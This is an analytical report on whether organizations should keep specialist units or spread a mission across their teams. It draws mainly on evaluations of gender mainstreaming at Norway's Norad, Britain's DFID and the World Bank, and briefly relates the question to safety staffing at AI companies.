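# Distributing safety work across an organization: evidence from mainstreaming and from AI companies

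## What it means to spread a mission across an organization

Most large organizations have a main business and several duties that apply to all of it. An aid agency finances schools and roads, and must also see that women benefit from them as much as men. An oil company must prevent explosions at its refineries, and an AI company must keep its product from doing serious harm. Managers can give such a duty to a specialist unit, a team that works only on that duty and has its own head, staff and budget. They can also make it part of all the organization's ordinary work, which is usually called mainstreaming. Aid agencies adopted mainstreaming for gender equality in the 1990s. More recently, AI companies, including OpenAI, have moved safety staff from separate teams into research and product groups.

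Charlesworth (2005), in *Not Waving but Drowning*, traced the word "mainstreaming" to educational writing of the 1970s, where it meant teaching children with and without disabilities in the same classroom. Development agencies borrowed the term. The United Nations women's conference in Nairobi in 1985 asked for women's participation in "mainstream programs and projects", and by the Beijing conference ten years later, governments were promising to mainstream gender in every field from health to armed conflict. Mainstreaming then spread to other causes, including the environment, HIV/AIDS and human rights.

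### The 1997 definition and the problem behind it

Most official commitments to gender mainstreaming draw on a text that the UN's Economic and Social Council adopted on 18 July 1997. The United Nations' *Mainstreaming the gender perspective into all policies and programmes* (1997) defines the practice as assessing "the implications for women and men of any planned action", whether a law, a policy or a programme, at every level. The Council also wanted the concerns of both sexes to shape a programme from design to evaluation, and it named gender equality as the final goal.

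In the same text, the Council wrote that mainstreaming does not "substitute for gender units or focal points". (A focal point is a staff member who looks after a mission in one office, usually on top of another job.) This was overlooked in many later reorganizations, and an agency that closed its gender unit in the name of mainstreaming had no support for the closure in the definition it cited. The Council called the location, seniority and resources of gender specialists crucial and wanted their role strengthened. It asked agencies to issue directives instead of discretionary guidelines. It also encouraged the heads of agencies to hold senior managers accountable, but did not spell out what should happen to a manager who did nothing.

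The Council was trying to fix a weakness that the UN Secretary-General had described a month earlier in a report with the same title. The report described gender experts as often the main, and sometimes the only, people responsible for gender in their department. Agencies mostly addressed gender by adjusting a project's design or reducing its harmful effects, after managers had settled the priorities, funding and type of project. When the job fell to junior staff, or to people who also had other duties, they had little chance to shape policy.

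Having its own unit does not always protect a mission from being carried out only on paper. Risby and Todd (2011), in *Mainstreaming Gender Equality*, a review for the African Development Bank, quote a 1981 account of the women's office at USAID, the American aid agency. The office had a mandate to bring women into the agency's projects, but its programme budget had never exceeded one million dollars a year. It had no project money or technical help to offer, so its staff could only urge others to act. They relied on reports from resistant field missions to monitor results, "for whom paper compliance is a developed art".

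Charlesworth described a dilemma that applies well beyond gender. If women rely on general rules and institutions, their concerns can disappear beneath supposedly larger ones. If they get their own institutions, they risk a "women's ghetto" with less power and money than the general bodies. Mainstreaming was an attempt to escape the ghetto, but it carried the risk that women's concerns would disappear.

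### Four arrangements that share a name

Much of the confusion about mainstreaming comes from using one word for quite different staffing plans. AWID, an international feminist organization, described mainstreaming as a focus on gender in all of an organization's work, either instead of separate activities for women or in addition to them. An agency's staff may take the word to mean "in addition" while its budget office takes it to mean "instead". At least four arrangements need separate names.

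When an organization leaves a mission to a specialist unit alone, the unit does the work itself or tries to influence other teams from outside. *Offices of Goodness* (Schlanger, 2013) studies small offices inside U.S. federal agencies that defend a value constraining the agency's main mission. Its central case is the civil rights office of the Department of Homeland Security. Such an office may sit in working groups, sign off on documents, investigate complaints and report to Congress, but it does not run the agency's operations.

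Under a twin-track approach, the organization keeps the unit and also spreads the work. Risby and Todd quote a description of this "combined strategy", in which a central unit oversees policy and monitors progress while a network of specialists works across the rest of the institution. Development agencies also speak of two tracks when they mean two kinds of programme. The "two-pronged approach" in the Secretary-General's report combined attention to gender in all programmes with some programmes specifically for women and girls. An agency can run both kinds of programme without employing any full-time specialists.

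Embedded specialists work inside an operating or product team. In the arrangement most relevant to this report, they sit with the team every day but report to a separate head, who assigns their work, evaluates it and decides whether to promote them. They would be in a very different position if they reported to the team's own manager, even if they had the same desk and job title.

Full dispersal removes the separate head as well. Management closes the unit, or shrinks it to almost nothing, and gives its work to other teams. The former specialists may join those teams, or the organization may rely on focal points, training and checklists. Announcements of dispersal often use the language of the twin-track approach, so a reader has to find out whether a central unit still exists and what it can do.

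Corporate auditors describe this division of work using the three lines model. People in the first line run operations and own the risks that come with them. People in the second line supply expertise, monitor those risks and challenge the first line's decisions. Internal auditors, in the third line, check both and answer to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published the current version in July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*, and Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is unchanged. The lines describe roles, and one person can hold two of them. In the previous version, the IIA allowed organizations to blend first-line and second-line work, and it cautioned that the second line is "never fully independent from management", even when its head reports to the board. Marks, in *Is Risk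 Management a 2nd Line Function*, objects that the 2026 definition of the second line is so broad that a finance department or a production supervisor could fit it. Readers can therefore infer little about a safety team's freedom to object from the label "second line".

### The arguments for and against spreading the work

Timing is probably the best reason to spread a mission. A specialist inside the team hears an idea while it is still easy to change, whereas an outside reviewer sees the plan when it is nearly finished and changes cost money and annoy people. The Secretary-General made this complaint about gender in 1997, and it also applies to engineering, where a design choice in the first month can rule out a safeguard in the tenth.

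Insiders also know more about which parts of the product are fragile and which official procedures nobody follows, and colleagues mention problems to them that would never reach a formal review. Marks points out that an organization has few people in risk management and many who take risks by making decisions. A central team cannot attend every meeting where people make those decisions.

Having a dedicated unit can also lead other staff to treat its mission as the unit's problem. The Secretary-General found roughly this when gender experts were the only centre of responsibility in a department. The three lines model guards against it by leaving responsibility for risk with the managers who run operations, however many specialists advise them.

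But if forty managers share a duty and the organization fails at it, each can blame the other thirty-nine. Each manager also has a main task with a deadline, and their career depends on that task. Risby and Todd found that senior managers in aid agencies respond most to priorities that attract international attention and money, which bring rewards and promotion. A mission that doesn't attract these tends to fade between headquarters documents and actual work, which evaluators call policy evaporation.

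The UN human rights committees were instructed to consider gender in all their work, but in Charlesworth's account, whether they did so seemed to depend on having one or two members who cared strongly about it. In 1996 the chairman of the committee on racial discrimination said that directives to bring gender into countries' reports were "fundamentally misconceived", though his committee adopted a recommendation on the subject four years later. As of 2004, women held about 40% of the seats on these committees overall but only 15% outside the two that dealt with women and children. Charlesworth concluded that mainstreaming had made inequality harder to identify and to deal with. Her evidence comes from committees of experts who review governments, which differ in many ways from a company with managers and product deadlines, but safety work in a company could plausibly also depend on a few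 committed individuals.

The most serious objection is that a specialist who works for a product manager and thinks the product should not ship has to say so to the person who made the plan and writes the specialist's performance review. A specialist in a separate unit can object without reporting to that manager, but separate offices can also fail. Schlanger describes two kinds of failure: impotence, when the agency ignores the office, and capture or assimilation, when the office comes to think like the agency. In her view, an office avoids both only with steady outside support, for instance from Congress, the courts or advocacy groups.

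The two sides disagree partly because they have different situations in mind. On most days the specialist and the team want the same thing, and working closely together helps them get it. Closeness becomes a problem on the few days when the mission would delay or stop a launch. How much those days matter depends on how much harm one wrong decision can do. An aid agency that neglects girls in one school programme can often correct the next one, but a refinery may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

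### Three tests and their signs

Organizations nearly always describe a reorganization as a stronger commitment to the mission, so comparing cases requires signs that an outsider can check. Three tests cover most of what the arguments above depend on. Capacity is the expert staff, time, money and institutional memory available for the mission. Accountability means that a named person answers for the result and faces consequences for failure. Independent voice is the ability to raise an objection, and have it heard by top leaders, without depending on the people whose work is in question.

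| Test | Signs to look for | How a sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Full-time posts; a separate budget; someone who keeps methods and records when staff leave | The posts stand vacant, or their holders spend most of the week on other work |
| Accountability | A named owner; a required sign-off before a project goes ahead; a penalty for skipping it | Nobody has ever refused a sign-off |
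| Independent voice | Someone outside the product team sets the specialist's pay and promotion; direct access to the chief executive or board; protection from retaliation | The line to the board exists and nobody uses it |

Auditors have thought longest about the table's last row. In a comment on international principles of corporate governance, the IIA (2022) wrote that boards must approve the appointment and pay of the head of internal audit to keep the function independent of management. The Institute's draft of its 2026 model went further. According to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026), the draft's "essential elements" of independence included reporting relationships, authority over the scope of the work, unrestricted access to information and protection from retaliation. The Society, whose members are mostly corporate secretaries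 and company lawyers, replied that organizations can achieve independence in different ways and that a function should not be condemned for lacking one element. That is a fair warning against using the table as a checklist, but pay and promotion deserve more weight than the other signs because they influence what a specialist is willing to say long before any formal objection.

Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, adds the stricter condition that compliance staff should perform no business tasks. Few embedded specialists could meet that condition.

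### An invented example

Suppose a company has 12 full-time safety specialists in one unit. Management closes the unit and puts two specialists in each of six product teams, where each spends 40% of the week on product tasks. That leaves 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 full-time equivalents of safety work, or 1.2 per team. The company can truthfully announce that it still employs 12 safety specialists, even though it has lost 4.8 full-time equivalents of safety work, two fifths of what it had.

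The loss may be smaller than the count suggests. Some of the old unit's hours probably went into late reviews that nobody acted on, and an hour at the design stage can be worth several of those. The specialists also learn how the product works by doing product tasks. Other people may take up part of the job too. If each team has 20 other members, those 120 people could replace the hours of the missing 4.8 posts, though perhaps not the skill, by giving 4% of their time, or about 1.6 hours in a 40-hour week.

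The actual loss may also be larger. The 40% is an average, and product work is likely to increase just before a launch, when safety work matters most. A central unit writes test methods, training and incident records once for all teams. If each of the six teams instead spends 0.3 of a post on its own versions, that uses 1.8 of the 7.2 posts and leaves 0.9 per team for everything else. Resignations also become more disruptive. When one of a team's two specialists leaves, its safety cover falls from 1.2 posts to 0.6, and there is no longer a central unit to lend a replacement.

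The figure of 7.2 also does not depend on who manages the specialists. It is the same whether all 12 report to a chief safety officer who sets their pay and can take an objection to the board, or to six product managers with launch dates to meet. A company could cancel the product tasks and restore all 12 full-time posts, yet still let product managers decide whether to promote the specialists who check their products.

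## Norway and Britain: aid agencies with few or no full-time gender specialists

Norway's aid agency, Norad, abolished its full-time post of gender adviser in January 2001, and its director cited mainstreaming to defend the decision. In 2005 researchers evaluated what had happened to the agency's gender work, and Britain's aid department, DFID, paid for a similar evaluation that appeared in 2006. Both governments had backed gender equality in aid since at least the 1980s, but their agencies had few people to carry out the work. Neither evaluation compared the agency with a similar one that had kept its specialists, so the evaluators could describe what was missing much better than they could explain why it was missing.

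### How Norad lost its gender adviser

Norad had already tried and abandoned several arrangements, as Aasen, Hellevik and colleagues (2005) recount in *Evaluation of the "Strategy for Women and Gender Equality in Development Cooperation"*. From 1985 every unit of the aid ministry, which then included Norad, had to name a contact person for women's issues. In the early 1990s Norad put gender and environment advisers in a unit inside its director's office. Tension grew between them and the technical department's advisers on the same subjects, and by 1995 Norad had closed the unit. Embassies also had gender focal points who regularly met advisers from headquarters, but that network disappeared before 1997.

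In 1997, after five years of drafting, the foreign ministry published a strategy for making gender equality part of all Norwegian aid, alongside some projects aimed directly at women. The ministry created no new posts or units to carry it out, and mainly expected existing units to work harder on women's issues and report on them better. Norad followed with an action plan in 1998, which produced a handbook and training courses. Norad never revised the plan, and the foreign service's training institute later dropped the separate gender courses. In 1999 the government closed a special fund for women's projects, which had usually received 35 to 45 million kroner a year.

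Norad had two gender advisers until 1999, when one moved to an embassy and Norad discontinued her post. In its 2001 reorganization, it abolished the other post and added gender to the duties of an adviser on human rights and conflict. FOKUS, the umbrella body for Norwegian women's organizations working on development, protested in an open letter. Norad's director replied that gender work should continue as before. The director thought the old arrangement had not promoted mainstreaming and had often only added components to make up for weak programme design. This criticism was reasonable, since the UN Secretary-General had made much the same one in 1997, but the UN had wanted stronger specialists as part of the solution.

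The rest of the 2001 reorganization makes Norad's reasoning harder to accept. Norad set up networks of advisers on governance, on macroeconomics and financial management, and on private sector development. It placed an adviser from each network in each of its four regional departments to bring their knowledge closer to work in the countries. Norad evidently saw the value of embedded specialists for subjects it considered central.

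Norad relied on focal points for gender, some of them former gender advisers and the others junior staff. Their network only began work in summer 2002. The gender adviser who coordinated it wanted it to have an operational role, but the rest of the organization would accept it only as a way to exchange information. Meanwhile, four people held the adviser's job in about eighteen months. In April 2004 the government moved state-to-state aid from Norad to the foreign ministry, and Norad abolished the network during the move. Managers rejected or postponed every attempt to start another, although the ministry and Norad launched a joint network on the environment the same year.

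### What the evaluators found in 2005

The Norwegian Institute for Urban and Regional Research led the evaluation. Its team read policy papers and archives, interviewed staff and partner organizations, and did case studies in Afghanistan, Bangladesh and Zambia, which Norad had picked to cover different conditions. The team examined only bilateral aid, which Norway arranges directly with other countries, and focused on how Norad, the ministry and the embassies organized their work. Its brief excluded education, health and natural resources, although education turned out to be where Norway dealt with gender most systematically.

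The evaluators could not find the 1998 action plan in Norad's archive, and they learned what happened to it only from a former gender adviser. They also found no trace of the letters NGOs had written protesting the loss of the adviser's post, or of a seminar on mainstreaming that Norad had held with NGOs in May 2002. They filled the gaps with interviews and treated the missing papers as a finding. A specialist with a permanent post would probably have kept these files.

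By October 2005 Norad had one desk officer who split the week between gender work and managing support to FOKUS. A children's rights adviser on a temporary contract also covered gender. The foreign ministry was better staffed, with a gender adviser who held the rank of ambassador, a temporary junior officer, and a part-time adviser in another department. But the ambassador worked in the UN section, while the evaluators thought gender needed most attention in the country programmes, which the ministry had just taken over.

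The advisers could still raise problems. Norad's gender adviser had written a report every year since 1997, and the ministry's adviser wrote one for the minister. Both told their superiors plainly that mainstreaming was weak and that many colleagues regarded gender as marginal. Aasen and colleagues found no record of any response from Norad's management. In 2000 the minister asked for a meeting to follow up the ministry's report, but neither organization had a system for addressing the weaknesses the advisers identified. On the tests set out earlier, the advisers could report to the top of their organizations, but nobody there was required to respond.

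The ministry's annual letter of instructions to Norad rarely mentioned gender. In 2003 the government had promised to revise both its environmental strategy and its gender strategy, but in the letter for 2005 the ministry told Norad to work on the environmental strategy and did not mention the gender one. Norad had also produced two analytical papers on how it classified environmental aid and none on gender aid. The evaluators attributed this difference to pressure from environmental NGOs. FOKUS seldom acted as a watchdog in the same way. This fits Schlanger's view that an internal office needs steady support from outside, although here outside groups seem to have mattered even where there were few internal specialists.

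### Gender work in the embassies

Policy evaporation was easy to see in Norway's country strategies. The evaluators read four, for Zambia, Tanzania, Malawi and Uganda, completed between 2001 and 2003. Three listed gender among the concerns that cut across all aid, and the one for Malawi described discrimination against women at some length. None explained what staff should do about gender or with whom. In many countries, the most important talks were by then about macroeconomic policy, public spending and budget support (aid paid directly into a government's budget), and the evaluators found gender "conspicuously absent" from them.

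At the embassy in Zambia, two people were responsible for gender, and they spent about 20% and 40% of their time on it. They reviewed proposals for new projects, and colleagues generally took their comments well. They did not have time to attend the annual meetings of projects outside their own portfolios, so they could not check whether those projects delivered what was promised. Most of the embassy's staff believed that gender was so ingrained in Norwegian thinking that everyone considered it automatically. Yet some said they did not know how to apply it to a sector programme, and only one person acknowledged using the handbook.

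Norway also handed its agricultural aid in Zambia to the Netherlands, which managed it from 2004. The responsible Norwegian diplomat attended one formal meeting a year and had no direct contact with the projects. The Dutch aid policy of 2002 did not explicitly mention gender, apparently because officials assumed they had already integrated it. The evaluators saw little sign of mainstreaming in the five organizations that Norway funded this way. Dutch staff did demand action when an organization failed to follow up a commitment on gender, so the arrangement kept some accountability. But Norway's staff were learning less about the work.

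At the Norwegian embassy in Afghanistan, the officer in charge of long-term development aid was also responsible for gender. Norway gave the country 456 million kroner in 2004, much of it through an international trust fund that had no gender policy. The embassy commissioned a review of gender in its programmes, but by October 2005 it had not acted on the advice because it had too few staff. Aasen and colleagues found it remarkable that gender was absent from the main programmes, because the situation of Afghan women had been one of the chief reasons for the aid.

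Bangladesh was more encouraging. A local gender adviser had been in her job at the embassy for 15 years, and women's organizations there valued Norway's loyalty and accessible staff. Several groups said Norway still played a leading role in raising gender issues with the government. But one of the embassy's Norwegian advisers told the team that staff raised gender only on an ad hoc basis, whereas Britain's DFID was "active and pushing."

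### How much the lost post explains

The evaluators thought the main cause was a change in how donors gave aid, not the abolition of the adviser's post. Donors were replacing their own projects with joint funds and budget support, and were trying to raise fewer issues with each government. That left less room for gender, whoever was working on it. The timing also suggests that abolishing the post doesn't fully explain the problem. In 1999, when Norad still had specialist advisers, reviewers from the OECD, a group of rich countries that monitors aid donors, had already criticized Norway for failing to carry out its strategy. They repeated the criticism in their next review, in 2004.

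The spending figures are also inconclusive. Donors code each project by whether gender equality is its main goal, a significant goal or not a goal. Between 1999 and 2004, the share of Norwegian aid with gender as its main goal fell from 3.7% to 2.5%, while the share with gender as a significant goal rose from about 7% to 12.5%. The evaluators attributed most of that rise to higher spending on social services and governance, where projects tend to get the "significant goal" code anyway.

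The loss of specialists probably made it harder for Norad to adapt. Someone had to work out what attention to gender would mean in a budget support agreement, and in 2005 the evaluators found that hardly anyone in Norad or the ministry had tried. The part-time advisers spent much of their time on women's rights or projects for women, which left too little for mainstreaming. A full-time adviser would probably have done more, but one country's history cannot prove that.

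Aasen and colleagues advised the ministry to create a gender unit that could work on country programmes. They wanted Norad to restore a full-time adviser who would take an active part in mainstreaming, possibly reporting directly to the relevant director. They also recommended that every embassy appoint a focal point and that managers be required to act on the problems in the annual reports. Their recommendations kept mainstreaming, with the combination of central specialists and work spread across the organization that the UN had described in 1997.

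### Norway rebuilds, 2007 to 2013

Norway soon did much of this. With the 2007 action plan, the foreign ministry set up a gender unit of three people, headed by an ambassador. Norad built a team that had five gender advisers in 2013. A new grant for women's rights and gender equality provided 196 million kroner in 2007 and 307 million in 2013, about 1% of Norwegian aid. The ministry and Norad also chose several pilot embassies, which wrote their own gender plans, reported on gender in more detail and had dedicated focal points.

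Jones, Tvedten and colleagues (2015) assessed the results in *Evaluation of Norway's support to women's rights and gender equality*. They interviewed 23 officials in Norad and the ministry and analysed spending data. They also spent about three weeks in each of Ethiopia, Mozambique and Nepal, where they studied two projects per country through interviews, group discussions and exercises with local people. They studied Tanzania and Zambia remotely and in less depth.

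The rebuilding did not change the overall pattern of spending. Aid with gender as a main or significant goal grew from 4.3 billion kroner in 2007 to 6.7 billion in 2013, but total aid grew almost as fast, so its share stayed between 19% and 21%. By the OECD's figures, which are higher, Norway averaged 26% over the period and Sweden 60%. These numbers are rough because some Norwegian embassies used the code for "no gender goal" both for projects they had checked and for ones they had not.

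Results in the field ranged from very good to poor, sometimes within the same embassy. Norway supported rural electricity in Mozambique and Nepal. In northern Mozambique, the project's planners relied on gender training and focal points in the energy institutions. Electricity helped schools and hospitals, but few homes could afford a connection and men took most of the new business opportunities. The only tangible activities for women were small and separate from the main project. In one, women sold frozen fish and soft drinks from two freezers.

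In Nepal the planners built gender into the programme's rules from the start. They set quotas for women on management committees and offered subsidies to households headed by women. They also chose technologies, such as better cooking stoves, that reduced women's workload. Early results showed that the programme reached women and increased their role in the economy, though it was unclear how much influence the quotas gave them. Nepal had received less than 200 million kroner for energy since 2000, compared with more than a billion for Mozambique.

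The comparison is imperfect because power lines and cooking stoves reach households in very different ways. But both embassies belonged to the pilot scheme, so extra gender capacity at the embassy cannot by itself explain why Nepal did better. The same embassy in Mozambique also supported a soya bean project that improved women's access to land and seeds. Staff on that project tracked its effects on women and adjusted the work as they went. Jones and colleagues concluded that results depended mostly on the quality of a project's design and monitoring. Specialists can improve both, but only if someone involves them in designing the project and then follows the design.

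The pilot scheme had little lasting effect. Staff had found the detailed reports useful, but all three embassies returned to the usual shorter format when the scheme ended. Most of the dedicated focal points had gone by 2015, and Mozambique's was due to go that July. Gender policy staff in Oslo could propose a focal point but could not insist on one, because they had no say in whom an embassy hired. Use of the special grant also depended on local managers. The embassy in Mozambique funded 47 projects with it between 2007 and 2013, while the embassy in Ethiopia did not use it because its managers thought ordinary budgets were enough.

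Senior managers and staff still believed that Norwegians already knew about gender, thought of it as something Norway "does well", and saw little need for training. Staff at the embassy in Ethiopia had received one day of training on gender in the whole period. Managers were assessed on gender equality each year, but mainly on how they treated colleagues and little on what their programmes did for women.

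| Period | Gender advisers at Norad | Findings on Norwegian aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–1999 | Two | OECD reviewers criticized Norway for not carrying out its strategy |
| 2001–2005 | No full-time post | Aasen and colleagues found little gender work outside a few sectors, and annual reports that managers did not act on |
| 2007–2013 | A team, with five advisers in 2013 | Jones and colleagues found a flat share of gender aid and project results from strong to poor |
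| 2015 | 3.5 posts | Jones and colleagues found that pilot embassies had returned to brief reporting |

Norway did best in international diplomacy. It helped create UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, in 2010, and was its largest donor in 2012. It also pressed other UN agencies for better reporting on gender. In 2005 Aasen and colleagues had already found the diplomatic work better organized than the country programmes. It was also where the foreign ministry had kept a senior specialist throughout. The specialist may have helped, but the work may also have been easier, because a diplomat on a UN board can win an argument about policy without changing how a distant project operates.

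Rebuilding seems to have improved attention and reporting while the special arrangements lasted, and it funded work that ordinary budgets might have missed. The evidence does not show that it improved Norwegian aid in general. It could not easily have shown this, because all three countries the evaluators visited had pilot embassies, and they did no comparable study of ordinary ones. The 2005 evaluation mostly covered organization and the 2015 one mostly covered results, so the two do not allow a proper before-and-after comparison.

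### DFID and its optional policies

DFID was much larger, with a budget of nearly £4 billion in 2004. It called its gender strategy a twin-track approach. As in the UN's version, the tracks were two kinds of programme, and they did not commit the department to a particular number of specialists.

Jensen (2006) led the *Evaluation of DFID's Policy and Practice in Support of Gender Equality* for the Danish consultancy COWI. Between August 2005 and February 2006, the team studied DFID's work in Nigeria, India and the Western Balkans, analysed the department's projects from 1995 to 2005, and wrote separate studies of budget support, justice programmes and international partnerships.

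DFID's staff generally regarded its gender policies as optional. A committee with no special mission on gender had previously checked every project proposal for consistency with the department's policies. Jensen found that disbanding this committee had weakened compliance with gender policy. An organization can lose accountability for a specialist mission by removing a general check, even if no specialist leaves.

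DFID also had formal performance targets that covered gender in primary and secondary education and in maternal health, and these helped make attention to gender routine in those fields. Elsewhere, staff did not think senior managers valued achievements on gender as highly as other achievements. They tended to emphasize gender where local partners already did, so the places with the least interest in women's rights were also likely to get the least pressure from DFID. DFID as a whole reported results on gender only in the fields with targets.

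Jensen judged the number of staff too low to mainstream gender across the department. DFID was among the leading funders of research on gender, but its staff often lacked the tools they needed, such as guidance on handling gender in budget support. The Norwegian evaluators had found the same gap. The DFID evaluators could not say whether the department spent enough on gender, because staff applied its project codes too inconsistently.

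Nine of the ten projects with explicit gender goals that the team evaluated were contributing to gender equality, while gender was seldom prominent in budget support. This difference does not prove that a mission needs its own projects. Planners had designed those ten to help women, so the projects would have had to fail badly to contribute nothing. A mainstreamed project has other goals, and a modest benefit to women may go unrecorded.

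DFID was also a significant leader on international gender policy and contributor to girls' education. In India, its joint programme teams of people from different disciplines were effective at influencing state governments, which supports placing experts close to the work. Country offices with their own gender strategies and committed leaders also did better. DFID and other donors divided gender work within a country according to which of them happened to have the right staff there at the time.

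The British and Norwegian findings are very similar, but they are not fully independent. Britha Mikkelsen of COWI checked the quality of the Norwegian evaluation and helped lead the British one, and the Norwegian team had read early background papers for DFID's study. Both teams also examined agencies while donors were moving towards budget support. Together, the two evaluations are therefore weaker evidence that thin staffing caused the trouble than two fully independent studies would be. The finding about the disbanded committee is more specific and identifies a plausible mechanism, but DFID was changing so much at the time that other causes could have contributed.

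Jones and colleagues cite a 2013 Norad study in which Norway's level of gender aid was far below Britain's. They also suggested that Norway set up a unit like DFID's gender helpdesk, which by 2015 was a central source of expertise. The Norwegian unit would answer requests from embassies and check their yearly reports.

Britain's International Development (Gender Equality) Act 2014 requires ministers to consider the desirability of reducing gender inequality before they provide development aid. The Act made it harder to call gender optional, but it does not oblige ministers to employ specialists or reach a particular result. In September 2020 the government merged DFID with the Foreign Office. Norad had lost its focal-point network when Norway transferred country programmes to its foreign ministry in 2004, and the transfer had further weakened its gender adviser. Britain's merger carried a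 similar risk, since the new department had to fit DFID's specialists into a ministry whose main business was diplomacy.

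## The World Bank: gender without a mandatory review, environment with one

The World Bank lends to governments for roads, schools and other development projects. Its staff were supposed to look after both the environment and gender equality in their ordinary lending, so the two missions can be compared within one organization, which the Norwegian and British evaluations did not allow. Bank rules required an environmental assessment of projects before the Bank financed them. For gender, the Bank had a policy and, from 2001, a detailed plan for holding managers accountable, but no required review.

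Most of the evidence comes from the World Bank's *Gender and Development* (2010), written by the Independent Evaluation Group, a unit that reports to the Bank's board. The evaluators read the documents of 1,183 investment projects that the Bank approved in fiscal years 2002 to 2008 in 93 countries, and studied results in 12 of those countries.

### What staff had to do at each stage

From 1984 the Bank told staff appraising a project to consider, where relevant, whether it would put women at a disadvantage and how its design could prevent this. In 2003 the Bank replaced that instruction with a new policy. Staff would assess gender issues in each borrowing country, and the Bank's lending strategy for the country would name the sectors where those issues mattered most. The policy required only projects in those sectors to address gender. If a strategy named only health and education, a team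 preparing a farming project could ignore gender and still comply with the policy. A few other policies, such as the one on resettling people, continued to require attention to women in particular projects.

The environmental rules applied project by project, as the evaluators showed by setting the two procedures side by side.

| Stage | Environment | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Staff put each proposed project in one of four risk categories; the borrower assesses the likely damage in as much depth as the risk requires; the Bank reviews the assessment in consultation with a regional environment unit | No equivalent; two regions that used to review gender during preparation stopped |
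| Implementation | The borrower reports on the protective measures it agreed to, some of them in the loan contract, and Bank staff supervise them | No equivalent; the Bank removed a check box on gender goals from its supervision reports |
| Completion | Guidelines suggest considering the effect on the environment | The completion report has a heading that includes gender |

The share of relevant projects that dealt with gender peaked at 64% in fiscal 2003 and later declined. The decline began around the time the Bank narrowed its policy, though the evaluators did not claim that one caused the other. *World Bank moving backwards on gender?* (2010), by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the Bank, repeated the finding that implementation had weakened.

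The Bank's managers disputed the trend. The evaluators had checked projects for an analysis of gender issues, consultation with both men and women, planned activities, and monitoring. Managers counted only the analysis, which a team could complete by writing a few good pages. By that measure, the Bank had nearly returned to its 2003 level by 2008, but the other three measures had declined. Managers replied that the Bank was making more loans for general education reform, which scored badly because the projects did not track boys and girls separately. That could explain part of the decline.

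### Counting the gender staff

In May 2009 the Bank's personnel records listed 267 people under environment and 16 under gender. The same evaluation reports that about 64 full-time equivalents, or 0.59% of all staff, worked on gender in fiscal 2006. The two gender figures measure different things, so they do not show that the number of gender staff fell from 64 to 16.

The 16 were people formally assigned to gender in the headquarters network for poverty and economic policy. The 64 came from a rough estimate by the Bank's gender group, which added up full-time and part-time work on gender across the Bank. Each region's gender coordinator, for example, typically spent about half the week on gender and so would add 0.5 to the estimate, even if personnel records listed them under another subject.

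The 267 environmental staff should therefore be compared with the 16, not the 64, because the 267 are also a count of formal assignments and leave out anyone who worked on the environment part-time from another department. Even that comparison is imperfect, because some of the 267 probably prepared environmental projects rather than reviewing other people's. The gap in hiring was smaller but in the same direction. Of the 1,390 people the Bank recruited between fiscal 2004 and 2008, 30 were hired for the environment and seven for gender.

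A mandatory review probably explains part of the difference. If staff must screen every project, managers who cut the environmental team will soon have loans waiting for someone qualified to read the assessments. No such queue formed when a region had less time for gender work. The regional coordinators said that they and the gender contacts in country offices had taken on more and more unrelated duties. But the Bank may also have had other reasons to hire environmental specialists, and its gender staffing was not unusually low. An outside comparison, which used another method, put the Bank's share of gender specialists at 0.8%, the highest of the multilateral institutions it covered. The evaluators reached no conclusion on whether the Bank had enough gender specialists.

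### The same complaint in 1995, 2005 and 2010

Risby and Todd compared passages from three of the Bank's gender evaluations and called the failures they described almost identical. The earliest, from Murphy's *Gender issues in World Bank lending* (1995), is mainly about training. Staff had attended courses on gender, but nobody in senior management or the training division followed up, and staff had little reason to use what they had learned. The passage recommends using programme or personnel reviews to create incentives.

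World Bank (2005) explains that the Bank normally holds staff to a policy by reviewing their work at several stages, as it did under its safeguard policies, which protect people and the environment from harm by projects. The evaluators found no similar requirement to review gender at any stage. Regions had drawn up gender action plans in the mid-1990s, but nobody systematically checked whether staff carried them out. By 2010 the evaluators were reporting that the Bank had no standard way to "assess, reward, or sanction" the work of staff and managers on gender.

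These three findings don't describe the same system. The 1995 passage covers a narrower problem, and the 2005 volume combines studies from 2000 and 2001, before the board endorsed a new gender strategy in September 2001. The sequence is more damaging to the Bank than a repeated finding would be, because evaluators identified the missing accountability, managers promised to supply it, and nine years later a new evaluation found that they hadn't.

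On paper, the 2001 strategy assigned the work to specific officials. Each country director would oversee an assessment of the country's gender issues and use it in the lending strategy. Sector managers would ensure that projects in the priority sectors followed it. Regional vice-presidents would report each year to a managing director. The Bank also promised a monitoring system by 2002, an assessment for every active borrower by fiscal 2005, and about $3 million a year in extra funding for most of the early years.

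The Bank never fully built the monitoring system. The board received only three annual monitoring reports before fiscal 2006, when the Bank moved its reporting on gender into its general updates on sector strategies. Staff completed many country assessments at first, but produced or updated only nine between fiscal 2006 and 2008. The extra money was available in three of the eight years the evaluators examined. Between those years, regional coordinators relied mostly on trust funds, which hold money from outside donors.

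Staff in senior grades, who were supposed to be accountable, were also underrepresented in training. They made up 37% of the Bank's staff in 2008 but only 13% of the participants in gender courses. The Bank had also dropped the gender session from its orientation for new employees. Ravi Kanbur and Jan Piercy, who reviewed the evaluation as outside advisers, called the findings on training "quite frankly, shocking".

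Managers tried funding gender work before they tried requiring it. A Gender Action Plan, launched in 2007, brought in $36.8 million, mainly for economic fields that had neglected gender. Managers credited the plan with progress over the last two years of the period, when the share of agricultural projects that covered gender rose from 58% to 71% and the share of infrastructure projects that did so rose from 15% to 18%. The evaluators agreed that the plan had revived interest, but staff could still decline the money and do nothing. In their reply to the evaluation, managers accepted that accountability had to be clearer and offered a yearly review chaired by a managing director.

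The problem was still there in 2024, when the Bank's evaluators published another study, which covered the previous decade. It found that the Bank's country offices had a critical role in coordinating and tracking gender work but no formal accountability mechanism to support them, according to *Evaluation insights on International Financial Institutions' support to gender mainstreaming* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation department of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD).

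### How the gender tag works

By then the Bank was scoring every project for gender. It launched the current version of its gender tag in 2017, with a target of at least 55% of operations under its fund for the poorest countries qualifying. The Bank's evaluators explained the method in written answers published with *Gender and Development*, an event held by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, in November 2025.

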